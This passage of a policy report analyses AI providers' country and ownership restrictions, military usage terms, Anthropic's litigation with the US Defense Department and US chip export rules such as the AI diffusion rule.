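The department's export-control bureau, BIS, closed that gap at the end of September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced its own rule. The bureau's new affiliates rule extended export restrictions to any entity owned 50% or more, alone or together, by parties on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. Thompson Hine (2025), another law firm, describes the rule as modelled on the Treasury's.

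The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, China agreed to suspend its October restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The White House presented this as part of its arrangement with China, but the suspension applied to every country. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned clients in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted again.

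BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason and doesn't mention China, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce.

Both government rules start from named parties, whereas Anthropic's starts from whole countries. Even with the affiliates rule in force, an exporter could supply the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company that was on neither list, unless some other control applied. Since 2023, however, Commerce has considered where a customer's parent company is based when controlling advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further step that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they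 use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

| Rule | Whose ownership counts | Threshold | What the affiliate loses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Companies headquartered in any unsupported region | More than 50%, or other control | Claude | In force |
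| Treasury's 50% rule | Parties on the sanctions list | 50% or more, combined | Nearly all business with Americans | In force |
| Commerce's affiliates rule | Parties on the Entity List or military end-user list | 50% or more, combined | Goods, software and technology that need a licence | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| Commerce's remote-access rule | Ultimate parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Location of the ultimate parent's headquarters | Significant remote computing on advanced chips, unless licensed | In force |

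### Private foreign policy or risk management

Much of the evidence that Anthropic has its own foreign policy comes from its announcement of the ownership rule, where the company wrote that responsible companies should ensure that transformative technologies "serve US and allied strategic interests". No law required the rule, and Anthropic gave up revenue to adopt it. When the Commerce Department suspended its affiliates rule to secure a trade truce, Anthropic kept its own rule and later stepped up enforcement. For more than a year, it has refused to serve Chinese-owned subsidiaries that the US government left it free to serve, while the government was trying to calm relations with Beijing.

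The choice of countries also suggests a political judgement. Anthropic justified the rule on the grounds that authoritarian governments can coerce companies, yet it serves Laos, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan and Vietnam, whose governments also have broad power to do so. China and Russia differ from these countries mainly in their rivalry with the United States. Anthropic could reasonably answer that Turkmenistan has no AI industry to benefit from distillation and no large programme of cyber-espionage, but that would still be a judgement about states.

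The opposing view is that the companies are managing risk and leave the judgement of countries to the government. OpenAI's list supports this fairly well. The Commerce Department's list of "foreign adversaries", which it keeps for its rules on technology supply chains, has named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. Adding Belarus and Syria gives the eight countries OpenAI omits. A compliance department might copy an official list because it would be easier to defend. The ownership rule can be explained similarly, since its threshold comes from the Treasury and the idea of looking at the parent's home country comes from Commerce's chip rules. An American AI company would also have trouble in Congress if a Chinese military supplier were found to be buying its services through Singapore.

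This explanation is weaker for Anthropic's longer list. Many of the extra countries, including Libya, Somalia and Sudan, are under US arms embargoes, but so are Iraq, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, and Anthropic serves all three. A company that uses an official list to choose its customers can also extend a policy beyond what the government decided. The adversary list exists mainly to keep risky foreign technology out of American networks, and it doesn't require American companies to stop selling to the countries on it.

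The ownership rule passes the purpose test based on Anthropic's stated reasons, but the country lists are harder to assess because the companies give no reasons for them. Hong Kong's absence looks political, and Kosovo's looks accidental. Ethiopia and Mali may be missing from Anthropic's list because of concern about conflict, the cost of screening customers or lack of interest in the market.

The country lists and ownership rules have had modest effects so far. An Ethiopian ministry that can't open an account with Anthropic can open one with OpenAI or Google. The ownership rule has the same weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic described itself as the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies incorporated abroad. If that is right, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can lawfully go to a competitor. Exclusions that all three companies share should matter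 more. ByteDance develops its own models and was still willing to pay for Claude, which suggests that Chinese substitutes were not as good for at least some of its engineers' work. But the engineers did get access, and showing that the lists had held back Chinese companies, let alone the Chinese state, would require evidence of delayed projects or higher costs.

Under the authority test, there is no sign that the US government ordered or formally approved the ownership rule, but the government may still benefit from it. Commerce can keep its affiliates rule suspended to preserve the truce while Anthropic, a leading AI company, keeps refusing to serve Chinese subsidiaries at its own expense. If records showed that officials considered this when they extended the suspension, the government would be relying on Anthropic's rule, and the policy would be partly the government's. Without such records,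 the rule is best described as Anthropic's own foreign policy towards China, with a clear purpose but limited results.

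## Usage terms applied to governments and armed forces

Country lists and ownership rules determine who can become a customer, while a usage policy limits what customers may do. The policy applies to a defence ministry as well as a hospital unless the provider agrees to different terms. A company that enforces its policy against an army or an intelligence agency may be restricting how a state fights or spies.

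### What the policies forbid, and who can get an exception

Two of the three leading American providers revised their rules in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both restrict military and intelligence work by default but allow exceptions for governments that each company approves.

| Subject | Anthropic forbids customers to | OpenAI forbids |
|---|---|---|
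| Weapons | "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", or build software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | "weapons development, procurement, or use" |
| Surveillance | "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent" | attempts to "monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization" |
| Influence operations | "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content" meant to influence public opinion | "foreign or domestic election interference" |
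| Exception for governments | Contracts with "certain governmental customers" | National security use only with OpenAI's "review and approval" |

Anthropic's standard terms would rule out much of what armed forces do, including "battlefield management", so the exceptions matter more to a government than the prohibitions. Anthropic can tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy doesn't limit such exceptions to the United States, so a foreign defence ministry could in principle receive one, but it names no government that has. Earlier exceptions, announced in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns.

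OpenAI is more explicit about foreign governments. In its principles for national security partnerships, it expects to work with the United States and its allies, and to give priority to partners whose access helps preserve "a global balance favorable to democratic governance". An alliance with the United States is not enough. For partners that are not clearly democratic, OpenAI also considers human rights, legal oversight and the risks of the particular use, but accepts that "strategic alignment may matter". These principles pass the purpose test far more clearly than OpenAI's unexplained country list, because in them the company openly judges governments by their institutions and alliances.

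OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as a government surveilling its own population or other people within its jurisdiction. The surveillance limit that Anthropic kept in its military contracts covered only Americans. Neither promise protects a Pakistani living in Pakistan from surveillance by an American intelligence agency, although other terms might.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

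*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists many undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for the department's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

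The department had asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

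Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats conflicted, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

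Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department around the same time. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two largely overlap with what Anthropic had refused.

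The formal designation is dated 3 March and is based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

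Justice Department lawyers later abandoned much of the ban Hegseth had imposed on contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. They said a contractor could even use Claude to write software for a military system unless the department separately told the contractor not to.

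### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the department had issued its designations under two laws. According to Anthropic's court brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation relied on a military procurement statute and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process. The military procurement statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining claim was that it couldn't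 trust the company. Lin agreed that the department could choose any AI supplier, but ruled that it could not punish one for criticising it.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated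 Press).

The two rulings concern different statutes, but the courts also saw the risk differently. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Katsas was concerned with design, and Anthropic trains every new version. The evidence before Lin also partly addresses that concern, because the department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. Lin noted that the government's record did not cover the technical question of whether such tests would catch a deliberately planted refusal.

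On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work.

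The rest of the government has been less consistent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model despite the designation. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5. Citing two unnamed people, Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* attributes the loss to the government's own export-control directive that month rather than Anthropic's usage terms. The agency may have kept access to earlier versions. If the report is right, the administration's attempt to keep the model from foreigners disrupted one of its own intelligence agencies.

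### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. Military users could still run Claude because of the phase-out. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the American software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) said that Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

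One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

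Amodei's uncertainty is plausible because Anthropic delivers Claude to the department or its main contractor and cannot see the prompts or the risk scores that the government version records. No public evidence shows whether Claude proposed targets in Iran, summarised intelligence about them or did only routine office work. If a person approved each strike, even using Claude to help select targets would not obviously have broken Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

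Michael's complaint that Anthropic had questioned a wartime use of Claude probably concerns a different operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a software vendor, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. He said this before the government acted against Anthropic on 27 February, and so before the war began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use and no record of whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical.

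### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft had already applied its terms to a foreign army. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The archive was large enough to cover much of the population.

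On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith wrote that the company applied this principle in every country. Microsoft had not read the unit's data because of its privacy commitments to customers, but it found support in its own business records for parts of a Guardian report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

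No government is known to have ordered the withdrawal, so on the authority test it was Microsoft's decision. Microsoft based it on one unit's conduct, not on a judgement about Israel as a state, so it is weak evidence of a private foreign policy. The practical effect may have been small. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Employees and investors had pressed Microsoft over its Israeli contracts for months, and without the journalists' reporting the company might not have known what the unit was storing.

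### Accounts linked to foreign states

Providers also enforce their terms against users who did not disclose their ties to a state. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut out five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities, including some whose users had asked for help designing tools to monitor social media. A month later, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the authorities.

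Most of these bans can be explained without foreign policy, because a private criminal who did the same things would also lose the account. But providers allow some customers to do these things. While Anthropic was banning hackers it linked to China, its terms for the US Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations. The Department had permission under a contract that the hackers lacked, and Anthropic decides which governments can get such a contract. The companies also have to decide who is behind an account, often from technical clues that outsiders can't check. An intelligence agency makes the same kind of judgement when it attributes an attack to a foreign state.

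### A contractor's refusal or a private veto

The simplest defence of Anthropic is that a supplier may decline work. The company told the department which uses its product was not fit for and offered to help it switch suppliers. In Amodei's words, it had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Its two limits were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. Hegseth himself told Amodei that the department had many other vendors.

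Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. He argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a military relying on a product can't plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they have no say over Amodei. OpenAI concedes part of this in its principles, describing itself as "not elected", although it sets limits of its own.

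The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to the law, and on some questions there is little law. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that Congress has not specifically regulated autonomous weapons, which leaves mainly a vague Defense Department directive. The department can rewrite its directives, so an officer who follows the law on this point may mostly be following the department's current preferences. That strengthens the case for limits from outside the department, but Congress could set them as well as a company could.

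Neither refused use fits the definition of foreign policy well. Surveillance of Americans is mainly a domestic matter. Lethal autonomous warfare would affect other countries, but Anthropic's stated objection was that Claude made too many mistakes, which is a judgement about the product rather than a state. The effect on American power is also doubtful if Hegseth was right about the other vendors.

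The best evidence for the veto argument is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A commander who needed an exception during an attack would then depend on an executive answering the phone. The argument is much weaker against a fixed limit agreed before delivery, because the department can plan around it or buy from someone else.

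## Ranking countries for chip exports: the AI diffusion rule and its successors

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It put every country into one of three groups and would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. BIS never enforced it, but the rule is probably the most explicit ranking of countries for access to AI that any government has published.

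In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS says the rule is meant to protect US "national security and foreign policy interests." The rule was therefore official foreign policy, not de facto. It is less clear how officials decided each country's rank, or whether the Trump administration stopped ranking countries when it dropped the rule.

### Who was in each group

Buyers in the first group could import AI chips without limit. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI laws, lists 18 places in this group besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

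The third group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Iran and Russia. BIS would refuse their applications by default, much as it already did. Every other country, including Brazil, Poland and Singapore, fell into the middle group and faced a cap.

Licensing depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A German company could fill a data centre in Frankfurt with chips without a licence, but a Polish company building next door could not use the same exemption. If the owner of a Frankfurt data centre was Chinese, BIS would presume that the licence should be denied.

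The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the first group as places that have strong technology protection and whose technology industries are aligned with US interests. In *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, Winter-Levy (2025) sorts them into members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, countries with key roles in making AI hardware, and close NATO allies. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) adds that all 18 had sided with Washington in their policies toward China.

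An alliance with the United States did not guarantee a place in the first group, since 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group. Ireland was in the first group even though it is not in NATO. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, count ten EU members in the first group, while Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that had joined the EU since 2004 were in the middle group. Israel, India and Switzerland were also in the middle group.

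Officials may have worried about weak export enforcement or Chinese investment in some of these countries. Arab News' *America's AI iron curtain hurting allies*, an opinion article, notes that Hungary took 44% of Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2023. But Hungary's share can't explain why Estonia was excluded. CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* asked officials to state publicly any security or compliance concerns about Poland and the Baltic states, which suggests they had not. Leaving out all 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004 looks more like a judgement about a region than a series of separate assessments.

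### The caps, in chips

BIS set the limits in Total Processing Performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same TPP.

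A middle-group country's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP. Dividing by 15,824 gives 49,924 chips, which officials rounded to 50,000. The other limits convert the same way.

| Allowance | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap doubled by agreement with Washington | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
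| Nationally approved operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The country cap was a cumulative limit on chips added from 2025 onwards, not an annual quota. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse further ones. A country could get a cap up to twice as large by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policies with those of the United States.

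Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The White House expected most orders to qualify, especially those from universities and medical institutions. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company to stop a large buyer from splitting its purchases among subsidiaries.

### Approved data-centre operators

A company that wanted more chips in a middle-group country could apply to become a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance. BIS offered two kinds of approval.

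Universal approval was open to companies headquartered in the United States or the first group of countries, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An approved company could build data centres in most of the world without separate licences, but it could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the first group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. Approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

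Companies from the first two groups could apply for national approval, but they had to apply separately for each country and stay within the allowances in the table. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, was an obvious candidate. A middle-group company also needed an arrangement between its government and the US government, and might lose its approval if either government withdrew from the arrangement.

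Both kinds of operator had to meet US government cybersecurity standards, remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains and report their installations twice a year. They could not have ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of embargoed countries, or support unlawful surveillance. Without BIS's permission, they also could not train the most powerful closed models outside the United States and the first group of countries, although they could run AI models for customers.

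BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that approved operators' chips did not count towards the country cap. An approved American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Poland. Three such companies could have put 210,000 there without using any of Poland's 50,000. The cap therefore limited Polish ownership of chips more tightly than the number of chips in Poland. A Warsaw hospital, for example, could have rented plenty of computing power, but mostly from foreign companies.

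### What 50,000 chips could do

A cluster of 50,000 H100s was very large in January 2025. If the chips ran at 40% of maximum speed, which is fairly typical in training, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the cluster could have done that much computation in about 12 days. It would have needed about two months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the rule's separate control on model weights. Winter-Levy wrote that no existing model had reached that threshold.

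The cap was therefore high enough for a middle-group country to train a frontier model in 2025, if one buyer could get most of the allowance and the money to use it. The chips alone would have cost well over $1 billion. But the largest American clusters already had about twice as many chips, and developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

By late 2026, the same TPP allowance would cover fewer but faster chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 790 million TPP would cover about 22,000 of them. Developers have also learned to get more from each operation, so a cluster of that size could still train a very capable model. But it would be much smaller than the leading American sites, which have grown to several hundred thousand newer chips, and its owner would struggle to train new models while serving many users.

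### Arguments over the rule

The Biden administration had already tried making deals country by country. In 2023 it extended chip controls beyond China to countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because it feared that Chinese institutions would use data centres there or buy chips through shell companies. G42 eventually got Nvidia chips after it sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. According to Winter-Levy, the negotiations took months and frustrated most people involved, and officials wanted a standard procedure to replace them.

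The diffusion rule was supposed to make diversion to China harder while keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. It was also meant to give Washington bargaining power, since foreign companies that wanted more chips would have to accept American security standards. That bargaining power depended on buyers having no other supplier. US officials argued that China could not yet export many advanced chips because it didn't have enough for its own needs.

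Nvidia and the software company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". They argued that middle-group countries would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Both companies stood to lose sales, and in early 2025 Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips. Their argument was more convincing as a prediction about later years, because a buyer planning a ten-year investment has to consider who will be able to supply it in year five. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* likewise put Huawei one or two generations behind Nvidia and identified how middle-group countries would adapt in the long run as the greater concern.

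The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a business group, supported the security aims but complained that officials seemed to have bypassed normal rulemaking procedures. BIS asked for comments only after issuing the rule.

Many allied governments objected to the ranking itself. Three days before the rule appeared, Poland had announced a plan to become a European leader in AI, and Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025) called the rule a setback for the country. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, since a chip that a company could buy freely in Germany might need a licence to cross into Poland.

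The rule would have done little immediate harm to most of these countries. Even an Arab News article critical of the rule acknowledged that most of Central and Eastern Europe could not yet reach the cap. But the rule affected relations between states before anyone had to comply with it, because it showed friendly governments that Washington trusted them less than their neighbours.

### Rescission and the Gulf deals

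The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind and replace the diffusion rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined US diplomatic relations. In its announcement, BIS objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

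An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) had objected a week earlier to Portugal's place in the middle group and welcomed rumours that agreements with individual governments would replace the tiers. The first big agreements came in the week of the rescission, during President Trump's trip to the Gulf. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If those chips were as powerful as the B200, a year's imports at that limit would be more than three times what G42 could have had in the country by 2027 as a nationally approved operator.

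The deliveries Washington licensed were smaller and slower. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company could still buy more computing power than the diffusion rule's cap allowed a whole country.

Winter-Levy had warned that any replacement for the diffusion rule would need its own way to stop remote access and to deal with countries close to both Washington and Beijing. In the Gulf, the administration negotiated deal by deal, which Biden's officials had found too cumbersome. Under the new terms, the Emirates offered large investments in the United States as well as security promises, which makes this a clearer case of economic statecraft than the diffusion rule was.

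Leaving the old rule formally in place caused confusion. BIS had said it would not enforce the rule, but some of its provisions repeated earlier restrictions, and companies could not be sure which still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent was based in China, wherever the company itself was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement, although Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

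### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also began promoting exports. A July 2025 executive order created what became the American AI Exports Program. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes it as a way to select and promote "full-stack" packages. Each package combines chips and data-centre equipment with models, security and applications, so a country that buys one gets an American system instead of assembling its own from several suppliers. One stated aim is to reduce dependence on AI from foreign adversaries.

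Companies could submit proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to a Federal Register notice (2026), and the Commerce Department intended to decide on each within 60 days of receiving the complete proposal. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reports that several government lenders and aid agencies have started AI programmes to help developing countries pay. The State Department has also announced $200 million for AI-capable smartphones in the Indo-Pacific.

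The programme doesn't exempt exporters from licensing. It may still matter more than a chip cap to a country like Kenya, which has little prospect of buying 50,000 advanced chips without help. Washington can favour such a country by financing its purchases, without having to refuse other countries.

### H200 chips for China

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy toward China, the main target of its earlier controls. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not the more powerful B200. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

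An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
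- The chips must not go to military users.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

The testing requirement also lets the government collect money, because the chips, mostly made in Taiwan, now have to pass through the United States on their way to China. In the same week, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for many chips that stay in the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but taxing the chips when they enter the country has much the same result.

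The new policy reversed part of the old ranking. In January 2025, BIS planned to cap Portugal at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. A year later, China had no fixed national cap on the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. For every million H200s sold to American customers, up to 500,000 could go to China if BIS approved. By then the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product, so the administration could argue that it was selling China older technology. That argument depends on how far the H200 trails the newest chip when it reaches China, but BIS set its limit at a fixed TPP, not relative to the newest chip.

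The easier policy applied only to end users in China and Macau, and only to shipments from the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial for the same chip. This difference makes little sense if officials cared only about what Chinese companies could do with an H200. They may have wanted to control the shipping route, collect the tariff or discourage Chinese companies from building up computing power in countries where American inspectors were already struggling to track chips.

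### The March 2026 draft

The promised global replacement for the diffusion rule got as far as a draft. Reuters reported in early March 2026 that officials were considering licensing requirements for chip exports worldwide, with tougher conditions for bigger purchases. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from White House review later that month.

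Sorting buyers by order size would have avoided an explicit list of first- and second-class allies. But few countries could have afforded both the chips and the investment, so the largest clusters would still have gone to a small group, and wealth would have mattered more than it did under the diffusion rule.

### Remote access to chips

BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent access to them in Malaysia.

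The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit authority to control remote access. In November, the administration acted by regulation without waiting for a new law.

The November rule gets around the old interpretation by controlling the chips instead of the rental service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's workload across several buildings.

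The rule can also apply to chips that an operator bought legally for another purpose and later rents to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Besides closing the rental route, the November rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for embargoed countries and others of concern, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Customers there are exempt if they are headquartered in America or have an American parent, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exporter must still report these exempt sales.

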